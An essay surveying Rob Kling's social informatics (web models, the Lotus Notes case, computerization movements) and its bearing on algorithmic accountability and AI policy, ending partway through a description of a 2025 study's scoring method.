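# Rob Kling's legacy and its relevance to debates about AI's effects on society

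## Rob Kling and the social study of computing

Rob Kling (1944–2003) was an American computer scientist who trained in artificial intelligence and then spent three decades studying what happens when organizations adopt computers. He received his doctorate from Stanford in 1971, and his early posts included one at the Stanford Research Institute's Artificial Intelligence Center, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *SLIS professor dies at 58* (2003). His technical research combined fuzzy logic with planning systems, but he began writing about the social side of computing as a graduate student. King (2004), in *Rob Kling and the Irvine School*, recalls that Kling came to the University of California, Irvine, partly because the head of computer science there agreed to let him pursue that interest. He taught at Irvine for 23 years, then moved to Indiana University in 1996 to head its new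 Center for Social Informatics, which now bears his name.

King, a colleague at Irvine, tells a story from 1974 as typical of how Kling worked. Kling went to Chattanooga, Tennessee, to look at a much-praised computer system that tracked welfare clients across many public and nonprofit agencies, so that staff could coordinate services and not lose track of anyone. The system met its specifications, but when Kling interviewed technicians, managers and agency workers, he found that the social workers seldom used it. The agencies valued their independence, which a shared system threatened, and they could protect it by not using the system. Kling published the case in 1978, calling the city Riverville.

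Work of this kind went on for about 25 years without a common name, in the journals of several disciplines with different vocabularies. In 1996 researchers at a workshop in Los Angeles discussed possible names and found "social informatics" the least offensive. Kling (1999), in *What is Social Informatics and Why Does it Matter?*, defined it as research across disciplines into the "design, uses and consequences of information technologies", provided that it also considers how those technologies interact with their institutional and cultural settings. The last condition excludes, for example, a survey that only counts how many people use the Internet for some purpose, though a researcher in the field might use its numbers.

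Kling opposed technological determinism, the habit of inferring a technology's social effects from its technical features. In the 1970s and 1980s, people wanted to know whether computers would centralize or decentralize organizations. Researchers found that some organizations centralized after computerizing and others decentralized, even though one could argue from the features alone that computers would move decisions upward by giving senior managers far more detail about the shop floor or the newsroom. Findings on whether computers made work better or worse were similarly mixed. Kling (2000) summarized these results in *Learning About Information Technologies and Social Change* as "Sometimes X, and sometimes Y."

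Kling saw a pattern in these mixed results. Clerks fared worse than professionals on average. Secretaries, whom Kling called the aristocrats of the clerical class, sometimes gained more than the workers, mostly women, who processed transactions in the back rooms of banks and insurance companies. How a group fared depended a good deal on how much power its occupation already had. This illustrates context-dependence, the claim that the same technology has different effects in different settings. Kling would replace the question "Will the Web give the public better information?" by asking when it would do so, for whom, and for what purpose.

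### Discrete-entity models and web models

Kling and his former doctoral student Walt Scacchi gave the disagreement a more exact form. Kling and Scacchi (1982), in *The Web of Computing*, described two families of models that analysts use, usually without saying so. A discrete-entity model treats a computer system as a separate tool whose effects follow from its technical features. A web model explains the system's effects by its history, its supporting infrastructure and the social relations around it. ("Web" here has nothing to do with the World Wide Web, which did not yet exist.)

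Their first example was a planner forecasting the effect of a new freeway from a city through its suburbs to a rural resort. A planner using a discrete-entity model takes the number of trips as fixed, counts the freeway as added capacity, and concludes that congestion will fall. If the planner instead uses a web model, he or she looks at what happened after earlier roads opened, allows that a faster route may lead people to make new trips, and may conclude that traffic will grow while the rush hour stays about as slow as before. This planner may also ask whose land the road crosses and who is lobbying for it.

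For computing, the assumptions differ as follows.

| | Discrete-entity model | Web model |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is | A particular machine, program or technique; a socially neutral tool | An ensemble of equipment, programs and techniques that also carries social meaning |
| Costs and benefits | Largely identifiable | Only partly identifiable, and contingent on other systems and on how people organize the work |
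| Infrastructure (skilled staff, operating procedures, reliable power) | Separable from the system; adequate and available when needed | Part of the system; limited, and often outside the buyer's control |
| Formal goals, procedures and system features | A good guide to what happens | A fair-to-poor guide |

When an organization replaces an old computer system with a better one, an analyst using a discrete-entity model expects performance to improve accordingly. If it does not, the analyst looks for a separate cause, such as weak managers, uninterested users or a machine that was too small. An analyst using a web model starts by asking what people in the organization do all day, including who will enter the data, what else competes for their time, and who will maintain the programs. The expected benefit depends on the answers, and the expected cost includes a good deal beyond the purchase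 price. Kling and Scacchi held that forecasts from discrete-entity models tend to overstate a system's value and understate the time and money it will take. They added that pessimists use these models too, for example when they predict, without looking at how decision makers work, that computers will bury them in data.

They illustrated the contrast with Audiola, a fictional maker of audio equipment that was a composite of firms they had studied. In 1975 Audiola installed an inventory program called TRACKER. Within a year the accuracy of its stock records rose from 80 to 94 percent, the value of stock on hand fell by 20 percent, and the firm cut five clerical jobs, so the program paid for itself. A discrete-entity model describes all of this well.

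It is much worse at explaining the next few years. Staff who understood TRACKER left for better jobs, and the quality of its data declined. Overloaded purchasing agents put off updating delivery times. Audiola's computer came from a minor manufacturer, so a newly hired programmer needed 6 to 18 months to learn it. New products doubled the inventory to 24,000 items and slowed the machine, which also had to run the payroll and the engineers' analyses for paying customers. An add-on for tracking jobs on the shop floor often showed them in the wrong place, and the production controllers went back to scheduling by hand. Yet managers kept using TRACKER's reports, some of which had handwritten corrections. Kling and Scacchi thought neither "success" nor "failure" described such a system well.

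As its inventors said, Audiola cannot count as evidence for either model. They also admitted using the discrete-entity model as a foil, which invites the complaint that it is a straw man, since any competent manager asks about staff and training. They answered that hardly anyone ignores context completely, but that many published analyses ignore enough of it to resemble the model. They also conceded that the discrete-entity model, being simpler, has the real advantage of needing much less information. Kling (1987), in *The social dimensions of computerization*, accepted that it can describe the results of many simple experiments, and reserved web models for systems whose support is socially complex or whose operation depends on relations well beyond the place of use. Baillette and Kimble (2008), in *The Concept of Appropriation as a Heuristic for Conceptualising the Relationship*, note that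 web models, unlike the discrete-entity model, cover the use of a system as well as its development, so an analyst can follow effects that change over time. The Audiola story illustrates this difference.

### Lotus Notes at a consulting firm

Kling's 1999 article describes a real case with the same structure. In 1989 the consulting firm Price Waterhouse bought 10,000 copies of Lotus Notes, a program for exchanging messages, holding discussions and sharing documents across an organization. The vice-president for information systems sensibly wanted to help teams in different cities learn from each other. A team in Boston might be working on much the same question as one in Toronto or San Francisco, and they had no easy way to share what they learned. He considered Notes so revolutionary that nobody needed to show the consultants how to use it, and he thought examples might even stunt their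 imaginations.

Wanda Orlikowski of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied the introduction of Notes in one large office between February and June 1991, drawing on 91 interviews. *Learning from Notes* (Orlikowski, 1992) calls the firm "Alpha"; Kling names it as Price Waterhouse in his retelling and adds some material from the trade press. Electronic mail caught on quickly in the office, but the sharing of expertise, which was the reason for the purchase, did not.

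The junior consultants, or associates, were supposed to benefit most from Notes but used it least. Kling attributes this to how the firm paid and promoted them. Associates had to bill nearly all their time to clients. Learning Notes took 20 to 30 hours, and the firm gave them no training account for those hours. "What would I charge it to?" one of Orlikowski's interviewees asked. The firm billed associates out at about $150 an hour in 1991, so an associate who wanted to learn Notes had to find a client willing to pay $3,000 to $4,500 for the training, or give up evenings and weekends.

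Billing rules kept consultants from learning the program, and promotion rules gave those who did understand it a reason to keep their knowledge to themselves. The firm reviewed associates every two years on an "up or out" basis, and at large firms of this kind about half of associates lost their jobs at each of the first few reviews. The survivors could hope to become partners, with incomes above $300,000. Consultants competing for those few places wanted expertise that nobody else had. One told Orlikowski that "if you put all this information in a Notes database you lose power."

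Other groups in the firm used the same software differently. Partners had something close to academic tenure, so they could safely experiment, and they became modest users. Kling enjoyed this result because it contradicted the popular belief that a generation raised on video games would take to new software without training. In this firm, the middle-aged partners had better reasons to learn it than their younger colleagues did. The information technology staff, who faced neither billing targets nor up-or-out reviews, used Notes to trade technical knowledge. Tax consultants in Washington used it heavily to advise the other offices on changes in tax law. They had no need to hoard what they knew. They worried that the rest of the firm might see the Washington office as overhead, and sending out advice let them show their value.

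Orlikowski attributes the low use of Notes to people's poor understanding of it as well as to their incentives. Many people in the office had no idea what Notes was, and one thought it might be a new version of 1-2-3, the spreadsheet from the same company. The training was either a video and workbook or up to four hours of class, and it presented Notes much like any other program for personal use. Such widespread ignorance could explain much of the low use in the first months. The technical staff, who used Notes well, both knew the product and were exempt from the billing rules, so a study of one office cannot cleanly separate the two causes. Orlikowski also warned that the findings were early and might change. Still, the consultants who spoke of losing power understood what sharing meant, and better training might not have won them over.

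Kling compared this with the case of Ernst & Young, another large consulting firm, which built an organization around the same software. By 1997 it had 22 networks of consultants, one for each industry, technology or type of reform that it wanted to specialize in. Each network had a half-time person whose job was to write up the lessons of recent projects, press colleagues for theirs, and prune the databases. The comparison is suggestive, but the two cases are six years apart, and consultants in 1997 were presumably more used to networked computers than those in 1991. Orlikowski's later study, *Evolving with Notes*, adds a little support. It followed a customer support department that had introduced the program successfully, and where the distribution of work, the forms of collaboration and the use of knowledge all changed afterward.

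### What context-dependence allows one to predict

Technology does have effects of its own. Electronic mail spread through the office Orlikowski studied, under the same rules that held back everything else in Notes, because it took a few minutes a day and didn't require anyone to give away an advantage. What the software could do mattered a great deal, but in different ways for different tasks. When Kling's group could verify that a system had an effect, they accepted it at face value, according to Iacono, King and Kraemer (2003), in *Rob Kling*. Kling also cited research by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt on computing and productivity. Firms that invested heavily in computers and organized themselves to suit did better than average. Firms that invested heavily without reorganizing trailed the first group by about 10 percent, and did worse even than firms that had not computerized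 intensively. Computers made a large difference in both groups, but whether they helped or hurt depended on the organization.

Forecasts based on such findings are conditional. Kling's stated aim was to "predict (or at least understand) variations" in how people use information technologies, and by context he meant specific conditions that could be investigated, such as who gets credit for sharing what they know. Somebody who had read Price Waterhouse's billing and promotion rules in 1989 could have predicted that associates would use Notes less than the technical staff, and that a training account would narrow the gap. Nobody could have predicted either from the software's features. Some conditional claims are fairly general. In their studies of American cities, Kling and his colleagues found that computing tended to reinforce the power of whichever groups already controlled it, a pattern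 they called reinforcement politics. An analyst who finds out who controls the computers in a city nobody has studied can therefore predict whose power computing will tend to reinforce there.

Iacono and colleagues also claimed that, although it is hard to say accurately what a new system will bring about, someone with the right grounding in the approach can say with fair accuracy "what will not occur." Ada, the common programming language that the US Department of Defense began planning in the 1970s, may be an example. Kling and Scacchi attended an early meeting on the project in 1976 and published a forecast in 1979. They expected grave difficulties because academic computer scientists were designing the language for programmers at defense contractors, whose working conditions the designers had not pictured. King reports that Ada fell far short of its goals, largely for the reasons Kling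 and Scacchi had given.

The Ada forecast is one success, selected by a friend for a memorial essay, and nobody appears to have counted the forecasts that failed. Predicting trouble is also fairly safe for any large defense software project. The forecast still has some value because it named the cause beforehand, whereas "it depends on the context" is compatible with any outcome until someone says what it depends on. Kling and Scacchi knew that their models were weak on this point. They wrote that researchers who used web models had no sharp and simple description of the situations in which those models work best, and they listed careful tests against rival models among the tasks still to be done.

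## How colleagues assessed the work and applied it to algorithms

After Kling died in 2003, his colleagues assessed his work. They largely agreed on the research findings but disagreed about whether these amounted to a theory. That question became practical when some of them asked how to hold organizations accountable for their algorithms.

### Shared findings without a shared theory

Sawyer and Tyworth (2006), in *Social Informatics*, called the field "neither a theory nor a method" but a perspective, as family studies is. They listed five principles, which they credited to Lamb and Sawyer (2005), in *On extending social informatics from a rich legacy of networks*:

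- A computer system is a web of equipment, people, rules and habits, and nobody can usefully study the equipment apart from the rest.
- Research starts from real problems of design and use, and should help people make better use of computers.
- Social setting and history affect a system at every stage, from the first idea to daily use.
- People are social actors with their own interests and values. Institutions constrain them, but they can also change the institutions.
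- Researchers challenge accepted wisdom about computers and give priority to evidence from observation.

Much of this restates the web model and context-dependence. The idea of the social actor comes from a 2003 article by Roberta Lamb and Kling, who thought the word "user" was too narrow for someone who also belongs to a profession, a department and several informal networks.

Sawyer and Tyworth also listed what researchers kept finding: computers have paradoxical effects, their use benefits some people over others, their design has moral consequences, and what researchers see depends on whether they study individuals, organizations or whole societies. They said these results were no longer new insights. They wanted researchers to work out which arrangements suppress or magnify each effect, and what separates better computerization from worse.

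Sawyer and Tyworth's own case was an information system shared by police agencies around San Diego. Patrol officers in one agency rarely used it because its functions did not suit patrol work, the agency's culture gave them little reason to search it, and access was troublesome. Agents in a federal agency used it heavily, partly because their alternative was a dispatcher who often took a long time to answer. Others could check for these conditions elsewhere, although the study was unfinished and its results preliminary. Sawyer and Tyworth also attributed some of the low use to defects in the technology itself. They admitted that their two models, one of social actors and one that maps the relationships among people and machines, could not easily represent what particular technical features do.

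Other colleagues were more content with a collection of concepts. Lamb and Sawyer described a "resource kit" of critical perspectives, techniques for building theory from field data, and a common body of findings. Horton, Davenport and Wood-Harper (2005), in *Exploring sociotechnical interaction with Rob Kling*, picked out five "big" ideas:

- multiple points of view;
- social choices;
- the production lattice, meaning the clerks, programmers, engineers and managers whose work lies behind anything that comes "from the computer";
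- socio-technical interaction networks, Kling's late name for webs of people and technologies that an analyst has to study together;
- institutional truth regimes, roughly what an institution accepts as true.

Robbin and Day, two of Kling's colleagues at Indiana, gave a more mixed assessment in *On Rob Kling* (2006). They saw his critical stance as central to his work, meaning that he compared what people claimed for computers with what happened, and refused to adopt the goals of whoever had commissioned a system. He wanted computer professionals to learn this stance during their education. Yet Robbin and Day judged that this cornerstone "remains undeveloped", and that Kling died before he had a coherent theoretical framework. He left only the outline of a book that might have supplied one.

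They also saw a tension between causal and interpretive claims. The claim that billing rules kept consultants from learning Lotus Notes is causal, so further observation could refute it. Calling a vision of the computerized office an ideology interprets what people wrote and said, which requires a different kind of support. Kling made both kinds of claim and, in their view, risked treating "society" and "computers" as things that act on each other. Robbin and Day concluded that his work shows technologies cannot be directly correlated with their social uses. That goes further than Kling did, since his group accepted effects they could verify.

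Thirteen years later, Meyer, Shankar and colleagues, in *The Social Informatics of Knowledge*, reported that the main insights still held: unintended consequences are unavoidable, some groups benefit more than others, and each technology has several effects, which depend on how people design and use it in particular settings. The list is close to the one from 2006, and Sawyer helped write both. The similarity may be evidence that the findings are robust. But by Sawyer's own earlier standard, repeating them was not enough, and a manager or legislator can learn very little about what to expect from "unintended consequences are unavoidable".

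The subject matter had changed much more than the conclusions. Kling had nearly always studied workplaces, whereas by 2019 young children were using networked devices. Meyer and colleagues wrote that humans were no longer the only "knowledge workers", and their collection included a study of friction between staff and AI systems in Chinese hospitals. They also warned against assuming that a new technology changes everything. As an illustration, they quoted a 1958 account of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that sounds like a description of Wikipedia, with editors who continuously revise the encyclopedia while keeping a steady watch on world events.

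The sharpest disagreement over findings concerned power. In *The Evolution of Social Informatics Research (1984-2013)*, Sanfilippo and Fichman (2014) report that scholars in the field began to dispute in the early 2000s whether computing favors the status quo. That claim, known as reinforcement politics, was one of the field's few general predictions. Sanfilippo and Fichman also found the field splintering without Kling, its central figure. Some researchers now called their work "sociotechnical" and did not identify with social informatics, and Sanfilippo and Fichman end by asking whether the field faced further diversification or "extinction". That same year, Rosenbaum and Fichman organized a conference session in Kling's honor to bring the two communities back together (*Bridging Social Informatics and Sociotechnical Research*, 2014).

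These assessments come mostly from Kling's friends, co-authors and successors. An exception is Wilson's (2006) *Review of Understanding and communicating social informatics*, about the book Kling wrote with Howard Rosenbaum and Steve Sawyer. Wilson, a journal editor, complained that most of the book dealt with political context, and would not have turned to it for guidance on the field's nature and methods.

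### The Rob Kling Center

According to an older page of the Rob Kling Center for Social Informatics, which Kling had headed at Indiana since 1996, his death put the center's activities on hold, along with the future of social informatics at the university. Several faculty members, some of them his protégés, carried on the research and teaching and attracted new students. Indiana gave the center its present name in 2004, and the university's School of Informatics and Computing became a co-sponsor.

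The current home page of the Rob Kling Center for Social Informatics lists Noriko Hara as director, while an older page still lists Pnina Fichman. Hara and Rosenbaum revised Kling's theory of computerization movements. The Center runs a speaker series and a Ph.D. minor, supports faculty research, and gives doctoral students a fellowship and travel money.

The public pages of the Rob Kling Center for Social Informatics show little work on AI. The home page mentions no AI program, and the only other evidence is a few talks. In April 2023, Victoria Rubin of the University of Western Ontario spoke on educational, AI-based and regulatory answers to disinformation, according to TechPoint's *Disrupting Mis- and Disinformation* (2023). The Center's *Speaker Series* page lists a March 2024 talk by Susan Herring of Indiana University on face swaps and beauty filters, and what they mean for authenticity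 online. People connected with the Center may well do more work on AI under their own departments' names. Rosenbaum and Fichman, for example, had already written about algorithms for a conference of information scientists.

### Two routes to algorithmic accountability

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Digital Justice* (2019), Rosenbaum and Fichman asked whether people harmed by an algorithm's decision have a realistic way to get redress. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it labeled black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Those who want redress usually rely on algorithmic accountability, which means making the organizations that build or use an algorithm answer for its decisions. Rosenbaum and Fichman examined two ways of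 doing this and thought both were likely to fail.

Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application and the applicant suspects discrimination. An investigator taking the technical approach obtains the code, looks for the criteria it uses to sort and rank people, checks the training data for bias, and finds out under what conditions the program fails. If the bank refuses access, the investigator can try reverse engineering, which means inferring the rules from the software's decisions.

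There is an obstacle at every step. Trade-secret or patent law may protect the code. An investigator who does get it may find hundreds of interconnected algorithms, and needs specialist knowledge to pick out the relevant one. The harm may also come from several components acting together rather than from any single one. The training data may be unavailable, and specific evidence of bias in it is hard to find. Rosenbaum and Fichman think reverse engineering gives little more than speculation about an algorithm's inner workings. The teams that maintain the software change and seldom keep clear records. The software itself also keeps changing, sometimes with each use, so the version that refused the loan may no longer exist by the time the applicant complains.

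Some of these obstacles are less serious than others. A law could require the bank to keep each version of the program, and a complainant does not always need to know how the program works. If it rejects applicants of one race and accepts otherwise identical applicants of another, that is evidence of discrimination regardless of the code.

The sociotechnical approach treats the software as one part of a system that includes its designers, their employer and the people who use it. An investigator asks who decided what the program should predict, who chose the data, and whose power the program increases. To find out, the investigator interviews the programmers or observes them at work. Because the programmers work for an organization, the investigator must also talk to managers and other interested parties, and read the company's marketing and legal documents. At the bank, this might show that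 managers had chosen a harmful variable because it was cheap to collect, which reading the code would not reveal.

The sociologist Daniel Neyland spent three years on an ethnography of one team developing an algorithmic surveillance system. Few complainants can pay for such work or wait that long for it, and team members may have moved on before it is finished. This is awkward for social informatics, because Kling's circle reached its best findings through slow, close observation.

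Rosenbaum and Fichman therefore collected proposals that they thought needed neither route. The simplest is to monitor outcomes for bias against vulnerable groups, without examining the software.

Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors from economics and law would add a duty to keep records. They distinguish the training algorithm from the screening algorithm it produces. In hiring, for example, people decide what counts as a good outcome, which past applicants to include in the data, and which facts about them to use. The training algorithm finds statistical relationships in those data, and the screening algorithm uses them to score new applicants. The screening algorithm therefore follows mechanically from human choices. If developers must document those choices and store the data and the algorithm, an analyst can later test whether a particular input caused discrimination.

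The business ethicist Kirsten Martin argues that responsibility should depend on who makes the decision. In her view, a firm that designs its product to make a decision instead of leaving it to the customer is responsible for the result, and cannot excuse itself by saying that the product is too complicated to explain.

Several other proposals concern public justification. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, proposes that decision makers justify a system's outputs by standards that all reasonable people could accept. Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher, adapts a procedure from health care in which an organization publishes its reasons, shows that they are relevant, and allows appeals, and a regulator ensures that it does. Iyad Rahwan proposes that society decide how to trade off values such as privacy and security, then monitor whether algorithms comply with those decisions. In 2017 the Association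 for Computing Machinery, a professional body, issued seven principles, including explanation and an audit trail, but only as guidelines.

These proposals are less independent of the two routes than Rosenbaum and Fichman suggest. Kleinberg's scheme still requires someone to examine the stored algorithm, which is technical work, and the records of who chose what include much of what a sociotechnical investigator would look for. Its advantage is that developers must produce the evidence beforehand, so a complainant does not have to reconstruct it. Rosenbaum and Fichman do not rank the proposals, and they describe their contribution as "brush clearing".

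The paper belongs to Kling's legacy through the careers of Rosenbaum, who wrote a book with him, and Fichman, who has directed the Center. Little of its content explicitly derives from social informatics, and its reference list includes neither Kling's work nor any other from the field. Rosenbaum and Fichman took their sociotechnical approach from Neyland, the internet scholar Francesca Musiani and the geographer Rob Kitchin. Their remedies come from law, economics, business ethics, philosophy and computer science. Their remarks on a "utopian discourse" that presents algorithms as objective sound like Kling, but they cite other writers there.

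### A parallel from Data & Society

In May 2024, Chen and Metcalf addressed lawmakers directly in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief for the nonprofit research institute Data & Society. They argued that an AI system's safety and performance always depend on both its design and the people, rules and organizations around it. They cited Kling once, in a footnote on applications of this idea to information technology. The footnote refers to Lamb, Sawyer and Kling's *A Social Informatics Perspective*, a 2000 overview of research on socio-technical networks. Kling's influence on the brief is documented but slight, and most of what the brief has in common with his work is better described as a parallel.

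Chen and Metcalf's main source is older than Kling's work. After the Second World War, researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London studied a coal mine where large new machines had failed to raise output as expected. The miners had worked in small, stable teams, each responsible for its own tunnel and paid by the weight of its coal. The machines needed many men at once, which broke up the teams and hid each miner's effort. Workers grew dissatisfied and slowed down. The researchers concluded that they had to understand the machinery and the miners' social life as one "socio-technical system". Chen and Metcalf trace the idea through Enid Mumford's work on designing information systems, Wiebe Bijker's history of the bicycle and Sheila Jasanoff's research on national visions of technology. Sawyer and Tyworth had also built on Bijker, so some of the resemblance comes from shared sources.

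Chen and Metcalf ask policymakers to put three questions to any AI system, each with a case:

| Question | Case |
|---|---|
| What systems surround the technology? | At Duke University Hospital, the designers of a program that detects sepsis had planned around physicians. Nurses and technicians turned out to do most of the work of handling and interpreting its output. |
| What problem can it actually solve? | A federal law of 2016 made home health aides log their visits in an app, to reduce fraud and waste. Much of their work did not fit the app's categories, and the aides felt burdened and watched. |
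| What power inequalities are at play? | To train a filter for toxic text, OpenAI used a contractor in Kenya, whose poorly paid workers had to read and label descriptions of abuse and violence. |

The Duke case would have interested Kling because the program worked and the hospital succeeded in using it. However, the designers had left out the labor that made it succeed.

### Whether regulators can use any of this

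The main objection to all this work is that "study the context" gives regulators no usable test. An inspector cannot tell from it which facts matter, how much investigation is enough, or when a company has failed. The home-care app is a good example, although Chen and Metcalf do not use it for this purpose. Congress considered the setting and required that the system be "minimally burdensome", but federal agencies gave little guidance on what the phrase meant, and the states adopted intrusive versions.

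European legislators faced a similar choice when they negotiated the European Union's AI Act. Two parliamentary committees proposed that standards for AI should take account of "sociotechnical aspects" of a system. Chen and Metcalf report that the negotiators rejected this wording and that the final text concentrates on technical standards. They do not give the negotiators' reasons, so we cannot conclude from this that the term was too vague to enforce, but nobody could have audited a company against that phrase alone.

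Kling's colleagues concede part of the objection. Horton and colleagues offered their five ideas to practitioners as "a sensitizing frame", and expressly not as a prescriptive toolkit. Chen and Metcalf call their questions starting points and leave specific recommendations to a companion document. But they can reply that technical tests alone, though easy to apply, may measure the wrong thing, since a diagnostic program can pass every such test and still fail in a hospital that cannot fit it into patient care.

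A stronger reply combines the brief with the proposals that Rosenbaum and Fichman collected. Regulators can use studies of context to choose requirements that an inspector can check. For example, an inspector can check whether a lender kept its training data, recorded why it chose its variables, and compared its refusals across groups. Based on the Duke study, a health regulator could require hospitals to train nurses before they switch on a program of this kind. This approach also reduces the problem of time, because three years of fieldwork can inform a rule that covers every later applicant for a loan, even though it can't help one person who has already been refused.

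The reply has limits. Comparing refusals across groups does not show how large a difference is too large, and Wong argues that people disagree about fairness for political reasons that no measurement can resolve. A rule drawn from one hospital may also work badly at another, as context-dependence suggests.

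## Artificial intelligence as a computerization movement

Studies of a single hospital or consulting firm can explain why people there use or ignore a system, but not why thousands of organizations adopt the same technology at about the same time, often before anyone has shown that it will help them. In *The Mobilization of Support for Computerization* (1988), Kling and his frequent co-author Suzanne Iacono argued that this was due not only to sellers and buyers but also to loosely organized coalitions that promoted computers as the means to a better social order. They called these coalitions computerization movements. Artificial intelligence was one of their five cases, along with personal computing, office automation, computer-based education and urban information systems.

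The idea of a computerization movement came from sociology, where, as Robbin and Day note, researchers had studied social movements for decades. In *Computerization Movements as a Frame for E-Government Studies*, Davenport and Horton point out that sociologists had tied movements to grievance and resistance, whereas Kling and Iacono's computerization movements can form among people who simply see an advantage in them. A movement's beliefs make heavy spending on computers look legitimate and shape what buyers expect to do with them.

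### How a movement works

In *Revising the Conceptualization of Computerization Movements*, Hara and Rosenbaum (2007) break the theory into its parts. A movement forms around one or more core technologies. Organizations that support it raise money, hold meetings, educate the public and supply well-known leaders who give it prestige. Its supporters share a technological action frame, an account of what the technology is for, what problems it solves and how to tell whether it works. Vendors, journalists, researchers and pundits spread this account in public discourse. Organizational practice is what people do when they apply the account in their own workplaces, and the public account may misrepresent that practice for years. Most movements also meet organized opposition, or countermovements, though Hara and Rosenbaum allow that some may not.

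Davenport and Horton used the theory to study electronic government in Britain. The government called its program "modernising", a more attractive word than "privatising", although the program relied heavily on outsourcing. A 1999 manifesto suggested full implementation by 2008, but the schedule slipped. Several large projects became expensive failures, yet the government kept giving contracts to the same few firms, even after fining them. Davenport and Horton suggest that this was less irrational than it looked if the government cared more about privatization than about the quality of the services. Another possible explanation is that few other firms were large enough to bid.

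Davenport, Horton and their colleagues had also worked on EU-funded projects. Applicants had to use a standard template and describe their goals in terms of the prevailing vision. The projects rarely produced anything ready for market, but a movement can evidently prosper without successful products. The partnerships among officials, companies and universities outlasted the projects, and the partners became skilled at writing further proposals.

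Kling and Iacono found five beliefs at the core of computerization movements, and called the combination technological utopianism:

1. Computer technologies are central to a reformed world.
2. Better computer technologies can reform society further.
3. More computing is better than less, and there is no limit in principle to where it is appropriate.
4. Nobody loses from computerization.
5. Uncooperative people are the main barrier to social reform through computing.

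### Hara and Rosenbaum's 41 movements

Hara and Rosenbaum, who dedicated their article to Kling's memory, thought the theory had three faults. First, it was biased toward organizations, because four of the five original cases took place mainly inside them, whereas people share files and write open-source software largely outside them. Second, its classification was crude. Internetworking was the only "general" movement, meaning one that could transform whole societies, and all others fell into a residual category of "specific" movements. Third, it put too much weight on utopianism. They wanted room for movements that the public regards as destructive, such as those of spammers and virus writers.

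Hara and Rosenbaum's last complaint is the least convincing, as they illustrate it. Kling and Iacono defined a computerization movement by its advocates' wish to bring about a new social order. Hara and Rosenbaum include identity thieves and online stalkers, who have no such aim. If the definition covers them, it is hard to distinguish a movement from any widespread use of computers.

To replace the two-way classification, Hara and Rosenbaum took a list of 34 movements from the call for papers of a 2005 workshop, added some with bad reputations, removed some that did not fit, and ended with 41. Each of them then placed every movement on five scales:

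- inside or outside organizations;
- driven by the market or not;
- wide or narrow in its effects;
- built on a single technology or a bundle of them;
- positive or negative in the public's eyes.

They discussed their differences until they agreed, then looked for groups using formal concept analysis, a mathematical method for finding which items share which properties.

The groups had little in common. Hacking and online stalking formed one, and office computing, telecommuting, knowledge management and a few others formed another. They overlapped only in being bundled and fairly narrow. Artificial intelligence fell into a group with expert systems, virtual reality, digital libraries and e-science. That group shared nothing with e-mail, instant messaging and blogs except a good reputation. Hara and Rosenbaum concluded that no single test of success could suit all 41, and proposed several:

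| Test of success | Movements it suits |
|---|---|
| The general public recognizes the technology | Wide ones, such as e-mail |
| People take it for granted, as they do the telephone | Wide ones |
| It reaches a critical mass of users | Those outside organizations or driven by the market |
| Employers adopt policies for it | Those inside organizations, such as telecommuting |
| Lawmakers act to restrain it | Negative ones, such as spam |

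Hara and Rosenbaum knew that their sorting depended on their own impressions of public opinion and on when they formed them. They had disagreed about digital photography, for example, because it began with a single device and later included photo-sharing websites. They called the videophone a clear failure, since AT&T had withdrawn its version in 1978, and judged telecommuting unsuccessful because few people had taken it up. Video calls and working from home have since become ordinary.

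AI has moved furthest of all since 2007, when Hara and Rosenbaum described it as still in research and development, not yet on the market and known mainly to a small number of practitioners. They added that it might become market-driven if it grew into a full-blown movement. It is now a mass-market product, so it belongs near the wide and market-driven ends of their scales. Its movement has also succeeded by the tests of public recognition and critical mass, but these tests measure how far a technology has spread, not whether it has brought about the better society its promoters promised.

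### From big data to the current push for AI

A group at Indiana University applied the theory to the enthusiasm for big data that preceded the current enthusiasm for AI. In *Big data, bigger dilemmas*, Ekbia, Mattioli and colleagues (2015) found that most writers defined big data by its size, by the computing it required or by the limits of people's ability to make sense of it. They added a fourth view, which treats big data as a computerization movement. The term was spreading faster than people's understanding of it. At a 2013 meeting of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, all 150 delegates had heard of big data, but only 10 percent were prepared to define it.

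Ekbia and colleagues saw the clearest sign of a movement in the alliances among companies, universities and government. In 2007 Google, IBM and the US National Science Foundation began giving universities hardware, software and grants to teach large-scale distributed computing. By 2013 nearly 26 American universities offered courses in big data, with support from technology companies. Official documents compared big data's prospects with those of supercomputing and the Internet.

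Alliances between companies and universities are weak evidence by themselves that AI is a computerization movement, because the two would also cooperate on a technology that was merely useful. The gap between vision and reality is stronger evidence. British researchers built a program called Emotive that rated two thousand tweets per second for eight emotions, and said it could help "calm civil unrest". Ekbia and colleagues doubted that it could distinguish the happiness of Manchester United fans after a win from the happiness of royalists after the birth of an heir.

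Han, Gstrein and colleagues (2025), in *Every wave carries a sense of déjà vu*, applied the theory to the current push for AI. They compared the origin, momentum, diffusion and social effects of selected earlier movements with those of big data and AI, which they treated together because big data infrastructure had strengthened AI. They also examined the visions behind big data and AI and how people discussed adopting them. They found that the movements followed a recurring course, and concluded that technical innovation remained central to the push for AI but that shared beliefs and ideals were "equally influential" and had kept mobilizing people while the technology and infrastructure changed.

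Historical comparison can show that grand visions accompanied each wave of adoption, but the claim that these visions mattered "equally" with the technology is harder to support. It would require cases that separate the two, such as a useful technology that nobody campaigned for, or a poor one with an inspiring campaign. Still, Han and colleagues are a clear, documented example of Kling's influence, since they took their whole framework from Kling and Iacono.

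### The five beliefs in the age of ChatGPT

If AI is a computerization movement of the kind Kling and Iacono described, its leaders should hold the five beliefs. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analyzed 14 texts that seven AI executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025, looking for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina assembled this idea from later critics such as Evgeny Morozov and Meredith Broussard, so it overlaps with Kling and Iacono's list but was not taken from it.

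Pérez-Urbina marked sentences that expressed or contradicted this trust, counted them per thousand words, and gave the more central claims double weight. Each text then had a score *P* for trust and a score *A* against it, from which Pérez-Urbina calculated two measures:

- adherence = *P* − *A*
- balance = min(*P*, *A*) / (*P* + *A*)

A text with *P* = 10 and *A* = 5 has an adherence of 5, so it leans toward trust. Its balance is one third, where one half is perfect balance, so it also includes a fair amount of the opposing view.

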